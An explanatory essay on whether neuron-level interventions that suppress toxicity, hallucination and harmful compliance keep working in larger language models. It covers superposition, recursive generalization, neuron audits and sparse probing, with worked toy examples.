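# Does neuron-level control of unwanted behaviour survive as language models grow larger?

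## Neurons, features and what it would mean for control to survive

Neuron-level control changes how a language model behaves without retraining it. An engineer picks a small set of neurons, the model's internal units, and weakens, strengthens or switches them off while the model runs. Researchers have tried this against hallucination (plausible but false statements), toxic language and compliance with harmful requests. In an early success, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) reported in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* that strengthening only ten neurons cut the toxicity of text from GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that is tiny by current standards, by almost half. Researchers disagree about whether a handful of neurons can still give that much control over a model hundreds of times larger, partly because they disagree about what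 a neuron is.

### What a neuron computes

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. For each token, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer adds to these numbers rather than replacing them. In the formula given in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the stream after a layer equals the stream before it plus the outputs of two blocks. The attention block brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP block (also known as a feed-forward network) works on one token at a time.

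Neurons are the hidden units of the MLP block. Meta's Llama models and many other recent ones use a gated design, SwiGLU, and Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, explain how a single unit of this type works. It has a gate vector, an input vector and an output vector, each as long as the residual stream, and none of them changes once training ends. For each token the computation runs like this:

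1. The layer normalises the residual stream to a standard scale. Call the result x.
2. The neuron takes the dot product of x with its gate vector g and, separately, with its input vector u. (A dot product multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. It is large when the two point the same way.) This gives a gate score and an input score.
3. A function named Swish bends the gate score. Large positive scores pass through almost unchanged, so 3 becomes about 2.86, while strongly negative ones shrink to almost nothing, so −6 becomes about −0.015.
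4. The bent gate score times the input score is the activation, a single number: a = Swish(g · x) × (u · x).
5. The activation multiplies the output vector w, and the block adds the product to the residual stream.

Since the input score can be negative, the activation can be too. When it is, the neuron subtracts its output vector instead of adding it. For example, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the model towards the word "John" by subtracting its output vector, both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. "Amplifying a neuron" therefore means strengthening whatever it contributes at that moment, whether it is adding or subtracting its output vector.

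A whole MLP layer with n neurons adds up their contributions:

layer output = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

Geva and colleagues gave this formula for older models without gates, but it also holds for gated ones. The output vectors stay the same while the activations change with every token. Each neuron has its own term in the sum, so an experimenter can alter one term without changing the others in that layer, and all neuron-level control depends on this.

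According to Meta's technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the eight-billion-parameter model has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, for a total of 458,752 neurons. Its residual stream has 4,096 entries, so each neuron has 3 × 4,096 = 12,288 weights, and the neurons together hold about 5.6 billion of the model's 8 billion parameters.

(A warning about the word. *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) counts 4,096 "neurons" per layer in the same model, meaning the entries of the residual stream. Those are different objects. As Arora and colleagues point out, the MLP applies its nonlinear function to each hidden unit separately, which gives hidden units a special standing that the entries of the block's output lack. Here "neuron" always means the hidden unit.)

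### Features, steering vectors and latents

A feature is a concept or property that the model represents, such as "this text is in French" or "the user is angry". Researchers usually picture it as a direction in the space of activations. The further the activations extend along that direction, the more strongly the model represents the concept. The direction may correspond to a single neuron or combine many.

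A polysemantic neuron responds to, or contributes to, several seemingly unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recounts the most famous case, a unit in an image model that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The word "seemingly" matters because, as Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) note in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, whether a neuron counts as polysemantic depends on what one is willing to treat as a single concept. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions, however, that polysemantic neurons do not by themselves prove this hypothesis.

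A steering vector is a direction that an experimenter adds to the residual stream to push the model towards or away from a behaviour. *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions* (2025) describes a standard method, contrastive activation addition, which computes the vector by averaging the difference between the residual stream on examples that show the behaviour and on examples that do not.

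The main alternative to controlling neurons is to control the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to approximate a model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry, called a latent, has a strength and a direction, much as a neuron does, and experimenters can zero or amplify it in the same way. Unlike a neuron, though, a latent is part of an approximation of the model rather than the model itself, and that approximation leaves some error.

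### Zeroing, rescaling and adding a vector

Suppose a toy model's residual stream has two entries. Raising the first makes insults more likely, and raising the second improves the grammar. The MLP layer has three neurons with output vectors w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (0, 1) and w₃ = (2, 1). On a token in the middle of an angry reply, the neurons' activations are 2, 3 and 1, so the layer adds 2(1, 0) + 3(0, 1) + 1(2, 1) = (4, 4) to the residual stream. On a token in a harmless sentence, the activations are 0, 2 and 0, so the layer adds (0, 2).

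| Intervention | Added on the angry token | Added on the harmless token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | (4, 4) | (0, 2) |
| Zero neuron 3 | (2, 3) | (0, 2) |
| Halve neuron 3 | (3, 3.5) | (0, 2) |
| Triple neuron 3 | (8, 6) | (0, 2) |
| Zero neurons 1 and 3 | (0, 3) | (0, 2) |
| Add the vector (−2, 0) | (2, 4) | (−2, 2) |

Zeroing neuron 3 removes half of the push towards insults and a quarter of the push towards good grammar, because that neuron serves both. Removing the whole push towards insults takes two neurons. The steering vector spares the grammar but also shifts the harmless token, where there was nothing to correct. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector", and the table shows why: it supplies a fixed direction, but only when the context activates it. (The toy flatters the steering vector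 a little. In a real model nobody knows the exact direction for insults, and an estimated one may well overlap with the direction for something else.)

Zeroing and halving a neuron are both ways of scaling its activation. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) writes this as h′ = αh for the chosen neurons, where h is a neuron's activation and α is the scaling factor. Setting α to 0 switches the neuron off, and setting it to 1 leaves it unchanged. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied the factor from 0 to 3 on neurons that they had linked to hallucination. In *CANS*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) give every neuron in the model its own factor and multiply that factor into the neuron's output vector. Halving the output vector w₃ has the same effect as halving the activation a₃, but the change is stored in the weights and adds no computation when the model runs.

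Some experimenters set a neuron to its average activation instead of to zero, because the rest of the network may rarely receive a zero from it. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* also describes a hybrid method that finds the few directions along which a chosen group of neurons varies most, then strengthens or weakens the group's current activity along them.

The arithmetic in the table is exact only for one layer. Every later layer computes its activations from the altered stream, so experimenters have to measure the final effect on the text.

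### The worry about size, and the challenge to it

Both problems in the toy example may get worse as models grow. If a concept depends on more neurons, no small set will control it, and if each neuron takes part in more concepts, changing it will do more damage. Anthropic (2023) objected more generally that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, and much of the field moved on to learned dictionaries. In October and November 2026, Cammarata, Tigges and colleagues, and Shone and Dunlap all argued that individual neurons are far easier to interpret than earlier work assumed. Their argument is mostly about whether people can understand neurons, which is a separate question from control, because a neuron's effect on behaviour need not depend on how easy it is to interpret.

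### What "larger" can mean

Designers can enlarge a model by widening its layers, stacking more of them, or adding experts. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many small MLP blocks, called experts, and a router that sends each token through only a few of them. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a family with both ordinary ("dense") and mixture-of-experts models. The mixture-of-experts models have 128 experts and use 8 for each token.

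| Model | Residual stream | Layers | Neurons per layer | Neurons in all | Neurons in use per token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 32 | 14,336 | 458,752 | 458,752 |
| Llama 3 70B | 8,192 | 80 | 28,672 | 2,293,760 | 2,293,760 |
| Llama 3 405B | 16,384 | 126 | 53,248 | 6,709,248 | 6,709,248 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2,048 | 48 | 98,304 | 4,718,592 | 294,912 |

The Llama models grow in both width and depth. From 8 to 405 billion parameters, the number of neurons rises about fifteenfold while the number of parameters rises fiftyfold, because each neuron's vectors also get longer. Other families grow less evenly. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) lists 36 layers for both Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, so the larger model is wider but no deeper. It also lists fewer layers for Qwen2.5-7B (28) than for Qwen2.5-3B (36).

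Qwen3-30B-A3B differs most from the other models in the table. It has twice as many neurons as the 70-billion-parameter Llama but uses fewer per token than the smallest Llama, and its residual stream is half as wide as the smallest Llama's. Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B goes further in the same direction. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) lists 256 experts of 512 neurons in each layer, with eight chosen per token and one more that is always active. Rescaling a neuron in such a model has no effect on tokens that the router sends to other experts. A result about "larger models" from a dense family therefore need not carry over to a model that grew by adding experts.

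### Four tests of survival

Control might survive growth in one respect and fail in another, so the question needs splitting into parts that experimenters can measure.

Test 1 is how many neurons an experimenter must change. This can be measured as a number or as a share of the model's neurons, and the two can change differently as models grow. One neuron in a thousand is about 459 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B and about 6,709 in the 405-billion-parameter model, so a constant share means about fifteen times as many neurons to get right. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured a related quantity, the neurons a model needs on each token to keep its predictions nearly intact, and found that larger models need a smaller share but a larger number.

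Test 2 measures how far the behaviour moves. Gao and colleagues, for instance, recorded how often a model went along with false premises, misleading context, a user's mistaken objections or harmful instructions at each value of α. Averages like these can hide differences between inputs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that steering vectors which work on average have no effect on some inputs and the opposite effect on others, and neuron-level methods should be checked for the same problem. Anyone comparing model sizes also has to report whether every model got the same α or each got the value that worked best for it.

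Researchers usually measure side effects (test 3) by running standard benchmarks before and after the change. Wu and colleagues used MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), BBH (hard reasoning problems) and IFEval (following precise instructions), and estimated how far the model's output probabilities drift on ordinary text. These results need to be read alongside test 2, because a model that produces only gibberish also stops producing insults, and a change too weak to affect behaviour does no harm. A fair comparison therefore measures the damage from each change at an equal shift in behaviour.

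Test 4 is whether the choice of neurons holds up on new data and new topics. Gao and colleagues chose their neurons on general trivia questions, then checked whether they still predicted hallucination on biomedical questions and on questions about things that do not exist, such as an invented medicine. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues did not directly measure whether the neurons selected on different datasets overlap. Neither check would settle whether *changing* the neurons still works on the new topic, which is what control requires. Larger models make this test statistically harder to pass, because with the same few thousand labelled answers, a search through 6.7 million candidates will turn up more neurons that match by accident than a search through 459,000.

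## Two accounts of why one neuron answers to several things

How much damage neuron-level control does in a large model depends partly on why neurons serve several functions. The standard explanation has been superposition, in which unrelated features share neurons because the model lacks room to keep them separate. In October 2026 Cammarata proposed a different one, recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one function and takes on related ones step by step. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists superposition among the field's core hypotheses.

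### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a tiny network in which they could watch superposition appear. Each number in its input x stands for one feature. The number is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze n such numbers into a shorter list h of only m numbers and then rebuild the original:

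h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the matrix W is the direction that represents feature i. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a list of constants called biases. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x′, giving more weight to more important features.

When a network has two dimensions for five features, what it stores depends on how sparse the features are. If the features are always active, the network gives each of the two most important ones its own dimension and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stores four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five, and their directions form a pentagon.

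Some arithmetic shows why the pentagon works. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and have a dot product of 0.31, while directions that are not neighbours have a dot product of −0.81. If feature 1 alone is active at strength 1, the five outputs before the bias and the ReLU are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. A bias of −0.31 cancels the small positive numbers, and the ReLU deletes the negative ones. That leaves 0.69 for feature 1 and nothing for the others. (Longer vectors would make up for the missing 0.31.)

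When features 1 and 3 are active together, the same calculation gives zero for both and 0.31 for feature 2, so the network misses the two features that are present and outputs one that is absent. Storing too many features causes these errors less often when the features are rare, because fewer of them coincide. If each feature is active on 10% of inputs, two or more coincide about 8% of the time, and this falls to about 0.1% if each is active on 1% of inputs.

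For a version of the network without the ReLU, Elhage and colleagues write the error as roughly

error ≈ Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. The first sum shrinks as the network stores more features at full length, and the second, the interference, grows as their directions overlap. Without a ReLU, a network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions. With one, negative overlaps cost nothing as long as only one feature is active. The switch between strategies is sudden. Elhage and colleagues gave a network two features and one dimension, varied the sparsity and the importance of the second feature, and found sharp boundaries between ignoring it, overlapping it with the first and giving it the dimension to itself. In the larger toy networks the less important features were the first to overlap.

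The dimensions of an MLP layer are its neurons, and the layer applies its nonlinear function to each one separately. This creates some pressure during training for features to align with individual neurons. If there are more features than neurons, they cannot all align this way, so features become patterns across many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many patterns. Elhage and colleagues also trained toy networks to compute absolute values on features stored this way. They suggested that real networks may be noisy imitations of much larger networks whose features don't overlap, but said it was very unclear what carries over from toy networks to real ones.

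Anthropic researchers still work from this picture. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) start from the premise that each neuron contributes to several features, depending on context. They add that even with a perfect list of features, unrelated features can end up with useless or harmful connections between them, because all features have to pass through the narrow residual stream.

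### What shared neurons cost

Suppose a behaviour draws equally on 100 neurons of one layer. Its direction has the entry 0.1 for each of those neurons and 0 for all the others, so its length is 1 (100 × 0.1² = 1). A second, unrelated feature also draws equally on 100 neurons, ten of which it shares with the behaviour. The strength of each is the dot product of the layer's activations with its direction. The table shows the strength of each when it alone is active.

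| Intervention | Behaviour | Second feature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100 × 0.01 = 1 | 100 × 0.01 = 1 |
| Zero one of the behaviour's neurons | 99 × 0.01 = 0.99 | 1 (0.99 if it uses that neuron) |
| Zero all 100 of the behaviour's neurons | 0 | 90 × 0.01 = 0.90 |
| Remove only the behaviour's direction | 1 − 1² = 0 | 1 − 0.1² = 0.99 |

Zeroing one of the 100 neurons removes 1% of the behaviour, too little to notice. Removing the whole behaviour requires zeroing all 100, which also removes 10% of the second feature.

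Removing the direction means measuring the behaviour's strength and then subtracting that much of its direction from the activations. When only the second feature is active, the behaviour's measured strength is 10 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1, because the two share only ten neurons. Subtracting 0.1 of the behaviour's direction lowers the second feature by 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1%.

In general, if two features share a fraction q of their neurons, zeroing the first feature's neurons removes a fraction q of the second feature, and removing the first feature's direction removes q². The q² loss is the worst case, because in this example every shared neuron pushes both features the same way. If five of the ten shared neurons had opposite signs in the two features, the products would cancel and removing the direction would leave the second feature intact, while zeroing would still remove 10% of it. So if behaviours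 do spread over neurons like this, zeroing is a poor tool, because zeroing one neuron has too little effect on the behaviour and zeroing the full set also damages other features.

As with the earlier toy layer, these percentages need not carry through to the model's behaviour. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found a single steering vector that pushes a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. He also found pairs of vectors where each vector steers the model towards its own task, but adding the two together steers it towards an unrelated one.

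### What width does to overlap

Two unrelated directions typically overlap less in a bigger model. For two random directions of length 1 in m dimensions, we can rotate the axes so that the first direction lies along the first axis. Their dot product is then the first entry of the second direction. The squares of that direction's m entries add up to 1, and because the direction is random, they all have the same average, 1/m. A typical overlap is therefore about 1/√m. In the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B, with 4,096 entries, that is 1/64, or 0.016. In the 405-billion-parameter model, with 16,384 entries, it is 1/128, or 0.008.

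By this reckoning, removing one direction costs any other feature about 1/m of its strength, and a wider model suffers less. But a wider model may also store more features. If it stores F of them, the losses add up to about F/m across all features. With an arbitrary starting point of one million features, the total depends heavily on how F grows:

| Growth in the number of features | Total loss at width 4,096 | Total loss at width 16,384 |
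| --- | --- | --- |
| None (1 million at both widths) | 244 | 61 |
| In step with width (1 million, then 4 million) | 244 | 244 |
| With the square of width (1 million, then 16 million) | 244 | 977 |

Geometry alone does not determine which of these rows is right. As Elhage and colleagues note, the number of *almost* perpendicular directions that fit into a space grows exponentially with its dimensions, so there is room to store far more features. In their toy network, doubling the dimensions only doubled the number of stored features, as in the middle row, but this was because there were many more features than the network could store. One of their working definitions is more hopeful, since it treats a feature as a property for which a sufficiently large network will reliably set aside a neuron. If the number of useful features is limited, a wide enough model can give each one its own neuron,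 which ends the interference.

If an experimenter zeroes s of the n neurons in a layer, a feature that draws on neurons at random loses s/n of its strength on average. Zeroing 100 neurons therefore removes 0.7% in a layer of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 14,336 neurons, and 0.19% in a layer of the 405-billion-parameter model, which has 53,248. If the behaviour spreads to 371 neurons in the larger model, zeroing them all brings the loss back to 0.7%. Removing a random direction in the same layer removes only about 1/n of the feature's strength, so zeroing does about s times as much damage. Whether that damage shrinks in larger models depends on how fast s grows relative to n, which experimenters can measure.

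Overlap has also been measured in real models, though not for neurons. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) began with a variant of the toy network that let them adjust the amount of superposition. With little superposition, the network stored only the most frequent features; with a lot, it stored all of them, and its error fell in proportion to 1/m. They then examined four families of language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and compared the tokens' vectors in the output layer, which turns the final residual stream into a score for each possible next token. The mean squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m. The part of the models' prediction error that depends on size fell almost as fast, as 1/m to the power 0.91 ± 0.04, so doubling the width removes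 about 47% of it.

This is good evidence that width reduces interference when the number of features stays fixed. A family of models normally uses the same vocabulary at every size, so the measurement could only fall in the top row of the table. It remains open whether wider models also represent additional abstract features, and how many. The measured vectors also come from the residual stream, whereas neuron-level control acts on hidden units.

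The overlaps can all stay near the 1/√m minimum only if there are no more than about m²/2 directions, or 8.4 million at width 4,096. In the paper's toy network, the frequent features took the positions with little overlap, and the rare ones overlapped more. If language models do the same, suppressing a rare behaviour would have worse side effects than suppressing a common one in the same model. That would be a problem, because some of the behaviours that worry engineers most are rare. Liu and colleagues expect the benefit of width to matter less above 70 billion parameters, where designers seem mostly to add layers. The Llama 3 models are a partial exception, since the width doubles between the 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions while the number of layers rises by just over half.

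Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, accepts crowding in the residual stream but rejects it for neurons in well-trained models that use their full capacity. She argues that superposition everywhere would produce too much noise, that correcting the errors would probably use up more than superposition saved, and that the residual stream needs compression much more than the MLP blocks do. She also cites a Goodfire method for splitting up a model's weights, which finds fewer working parts in the MLP blocks than there are neurons. If she is right, the overlaps that Liu and colleagues measured are weak evidence of how many purposes one neuron serves.

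### The car, the dogs and the V shape

Cammarata helped make superposition the standard explanation. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues described in *Zoom In* (2020) a circuit in InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier, where a car detector appeared to feed into a group of dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing the car as a combination of unrelated neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now thinks this was a mistake, arguing in the essay that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit with the same structure.

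The journalist 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, describes the experiments behind the change of mind. Cammarata's team traced signals through the circuit and cut individual connections. They found that the "dog" neurons detect symmetrical objects that face the camera. A dog's face and a car seen from the front both fit that description, and the signal later splits between the circuits for dogs and for cars.

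Researchers similarly reinterpreted the neuron that responds to both cat faces and car fronts. It detects V shapes, including a fox's pointed face, a flame and the spray from a fireboat, and round things such as balls and wheels suppress it. The earlier error came partly from the tools. Researchers used an algorithm to synthesise the image that most excites a neuron, but the algorithm tended to drift towards dogs whatever the neuron did, because the training set contains so many of them. The new version keeps the synthetic image's effect on the network close to that of real images, and it also looks for whatever suppresses the neuron.

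Anyone who looks long enough at a cat and a car will find some shape they share, so a description written afterwards proves little. The fireboat and the wheels add some evidence, since nobody would have predicted them from the label "cats and cars". A stricter test is to fix the description first and then use it to predict how the neuron responds to new inputs. Tigges and colleagues ran tests of that kind on a language model and still describe some of its neurons as "genuinely polysemantic".

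Cammarata attributes such neurons to growth in small steps instead of superposition. One neuron in a language model detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". 高 describes a longer chain in an image model, where a neuron for yellow rapeseed flowers comes to respond to other yellow things, round things, dogs in flower fields, and eventually broccoli. Someone who saw only the rapeseed and the broccoli would call the neuron polysemantic, although each step made sense.

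The two explanations lead to different predictions when a network has too few neurons, and Cammarata tested this directly by training versions of InceptionV1 over a 300-fold range of sizes. The networks remained interpretable at every size. The small ones had coarser neurons, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, while the large ones had separate neurons for particular kinds. According to 高, in the harshest test the team chose an early layer that signals cannot bypass, cut it from 480 neurons to ten, and retrained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were interpretable. One replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles, and two others detected various kinds of circle.

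Almost no neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. Cammarata found that with later improvements to the architecture, and the same model size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were. This suggests that the original neurons were hard to interpret more because the network's deep layers were poorly trained than because it had too few neurons.

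These results count against superposition in image models, though they do not contradict the toy network. In the experiments where Elhage and colleagues varied the size of the network, the features were independent of one another, so the network had no similar features to merge and could only drop features or overlap them. Curves at neighbouring angles are similar enough that one neuron can cover ten of them with little loss. Language also has many features that are similar in this way, but it includes arbitrary facts, such as which dialling code belongs to which town, that have no obvious broader category to merge into. If superposition occurs among neurons at all, it is likely to occur for facts like these, and an image classifier is a poor place to look for it.

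### The audit of Qwen3-32B

For language models, Cammarata's main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a dense model from Alibaba. The audit counts poles instead of neurons. Each neuron has two poles, one for each sign of its activation. The neuron adds its output vector when the activation is positive and subtracts it when the activation is negative. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results for mixture-of-experts models and for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

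Earlier results were much weaker. Cammarata recalls that in 2023 Anthropic's researchers scored the neurons of a small one-layer model on a 14-point scale and gave the median neuron a zero. In the same year, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. Both the models and the tools have changed since then, so the comparison cannot show how much of the improvement comes from the neurons themselves.

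With 90% of poles having one main function, only 81% of neurons would have one at each pole if a neuron's two poles were independent. Even those neurons could have a different function at each pole, and zeroing such a neuron would remove both. Zeroing it only when its activation has the sign linked to the unwanted behaviour would preserve the other function, but the intervention would be slightly more complicated.

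Cammarata warns that the numbers depend on how weak an activation the auditor counts. A neuron that fires strongly for the *Titanic* fires weakly for other voyages and for steam engines, so including weak activations adds related topics. The numbers also depend on whether "weak" means a low percentile or a small fraction of the neuron's maximum, and on whether an idiom in two languages counts as one thing or two. The tool made errors too. It looked only at the preceding text, so it missed that some of the *Titanic* neuron's apparently unrelated activations came just before the word "boat". In small samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, judged by their strong activations. Cammarata asks readers to treat any single score as a rough guide.

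Weak activations matter more for control than for interpretation. An auditor interpreting the *Titanic* neuron may ignore its weak activations on texts about steam engines, but doubling the neuron's activation doubles its contribution on those texts too.

Chris Potts of Stanford University, one of the sceptics in the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), considers the essay little more than a hunch. Work at Anthropic by Shone and Dunlap gives the essay some support. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The 90% figure still needs an independent check, and inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study for that purpose.

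Even if the figure is correct, a single behaviour could still depend on many neurons that each do only one job. For example, a thousand neurons could each have a clear function and all contribute to the same false statement.

### Opposite predictions for larger models

Suppose an engineer finds the neurons behind insults in a small model, weakens them, then does the same in a much wider model from the same family.

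If superposition is right and the number of features grows as fast as layer width, changing neurons to suppress insults should work no better in a larger model than in a smaller one, and possibly worse. The larger model would still represent insults as a pattern across many neurons. If that pattern covers the same share of a wider layer, an engineer has to change more neurons to get the same effect. Each unrelated feature that shares those neurons, which could include arithmetic or French grammar, loses as much as it did in the smaller model.

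If recursive generalization is right, the larger model should be easier to control. In the small model, one neuron might respond to insults, sarcasm and villains' lines in plays. The larger model has more neurons, so it would split this one into several narrower ones, and an engineer could weaken the neuron for insults without affecting the villains' lines.

| As the model gets wider | Superposition, with features keeping pace | Recursive generalization |
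| --- | --- | --- |
| Neurons to change for a narrow behaviour | More | Still few |
| Neurons to change for a broad behaviour | More | More, because coarse neurons have split |
| Side effects at an equal shift in behaviour | As large as before, or larger | Smaller |
| Abilities that suffer | Unrelated ones | Close relatives of the behaviour |

Both accounts are therefore compatible with a rising number of neurons for something as broad as toxicity or hallucination. Smaller side effects in larger models would favour recursive generalization, but not conclusively, because superposition would also produce them if the models ran out of new features to represent. Which abilities suffer the side effects is better evidence, and it also matters in practice. An engineer who expects side effects on behaviour close to the target can test the model on sarcasm and stage villains before release, but nobody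 can list in advance the abilities that happen to share a neuron with insults.

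## How many neurons carry a concept in small and large models

Researchers can measure how many neurons a concept occupies without steering the model, for example by finding how few neurons a simple classifier needs to detect the concept. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) did this for more than 100 features in seven models of the same family, the largest about a hundred times the size of the smallest.

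### Detecting a feature from k neurons

A sparse probe is a classifier that has to predict a property of the text from only a few neurons. Suppose the property is that a passage is in French. The experimenter runs labelled passages through the model, records the activations in one layer, and trains the probe on them. A probe that may use k neurons computes

score = c₁a₁ + c₂a₂ + … + cₖaₖ + b

and answers "French" if the score is above zero. Each a is a neuron's activation, and training sets the constants c and b. With k = 1, the probe is just one neuron and a threshold. If it does as well as a probe with 256 neurons, then a single neuron carries everything the larger probe was using.

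Choosing the neurons is the hard part, because a layer of 2,048 neurons contains about 2.1 million pairs and 730 billion sets of four. Gurnee and colleagues mostly started with 256 neurons, dropped those with the smallest constants, retrained the probe on the rest, and repeated this until one neuron was left. For small k, they also used an algorithm that is guaranteed to find the best set from a shortlist.

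They graded each probe by its F1 score, which combines precision P (how many of the probe's positive answers are right) with recall R (how many of the real cases it finds):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A neuron that fires on all French passages and on an equal number of Italian ones has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, so its F1 score is 0.67. Low precision with high recall suggests that the neuron responds to something broader than the label, or to several unrelated things. High precision with low recall suggests that it responds to something narrower, such as French nouns.

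The features ranged from simple ones, such as capital letters and white space, to parts of speech and verb tenses, and then to the programming language of a file and the occupation of a named person. The models came from EleutherAI's Pythia family. The smallest had 70 million parameters and about 12,000 neurons, and the largest had 6.9 billion parameters and about 524,000 neurons.

### Shared neurons for phrases, single neurons for contexts

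Gurnee and colleagues found what looks like superposition in the early layers. They probed for 21 compound terms whose words mean something different together than apart, such as "social security" and "prime factors". Many individual neurons distinguished a term almost perfectly from other word pairs that shared one of its words. But on a much wider range of text, the same neurons also fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. For example, one neuron in the 70-million-parameter model fires on both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

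The model can still recover a phrase by combining several such neurons. Gurnee and colleagues show three neurons from one layer that all fire on "social security". Each also fires on many other phrases, sometimes more strongly, but the sum of their activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens in the data. In a simplified version, each neuron adds 1 when it fires. "Social security" then scores 3 and a phrase that activates only one of the neurons scores 1, so a threshold of 2 separates them.

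Phrases suit this arrangement unusually well. The toy network with five features in two dimensions made its worst errors when two features were active together, but two different two-word phrases can't both end at the same token. The weights also suggest that neurons store phrases this way. Such neurons should combine large input weights with strongly negative biases, and Gurnee and colleagues found that combination mainly in the first quarter of the layers.

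Cammarata might reply that a chain of small steps connects "prime factors" to "International Coven". The steps are hard to guess, but Gurnee and colleagues did not follow the neuron through training, so they cannot rule out such a chain.

In the middle layers, by contrast, single neurons seemed to specialise in the kind of text the model was processing, such as French, code in the programming language Go, or US patent documents. One neuron in the one-billion-parameter model fires on the word "return" only when the surrounding code is Go, although many programming languages use that word.

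To see how much the models relied on such neurons, Gurnee and colleagues fixed them at zero and measured the loss, the standard measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. Zeroing one neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model but by only 0.2% in the largest. The loss on other kinds of text hardly rose. The effect on French shrank about 40-fold while the number of neurons grew about 43-fold, though the similarity may be a coincidence, since it compares one neuron in each of two models. The small effect in the largest model is still a problem for anyone who hopes to control a large model through single neurons, because it shows that a neuron can detect French very well and have very little influence on how the model handles it.

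### From 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters

On average, larger Pythia models needed fewer neurons to represent a feature, but the trend varied by type of feature. Programming languages and facts about people became concentrated in fewer neurons as model size increased, and some of these features had a dedicated neuron only in the larger models. Parts of speech and compound words hardly changed. Some of the simplest features of the text were most concentrated in the smallest models.

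Gurnee and colleagues suggest two causes. The first is that models learn features in rough order of usefulness, so even a small model represents parts of speech, while rarer features appear only in larger models. The second is that features split as models grow. A small model may have one neuron for words in capitals, where a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting on the internet. A probe for "all capitals" then needs more neurons in the larger model, even though each neuron is more specific, as recursive generalization would predict.

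Splitting also makes k hard to interpret. When a probe needs several neurons, the feature may be in superposition. It may also be a union of narrower features, like "athlete" in a model with a neuron for each sport, or a combination of features, like "living female soccer player" in a model with separate neurons for living people, women and soccer. Unions are fairly easy to recognise because only one of the neurons fires for any given athlete. Combinations are harder to recognise because their neurons fire together, as they would in superposition.

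The more serious problem for control is that a probe is designed to use the fewest neurons that suffice, so it leaves out any that repeat the same information. In the compound-word experiment, one to five neurons usually stood out, but each of the top 50 still had a high F1 score on its own. Zeroing the three that a probe selects might therefore leave 47 others that carry much the same signal. Gurnee and colleagues think the number of neurons involved may be much higher than the minimum a classifier needs.

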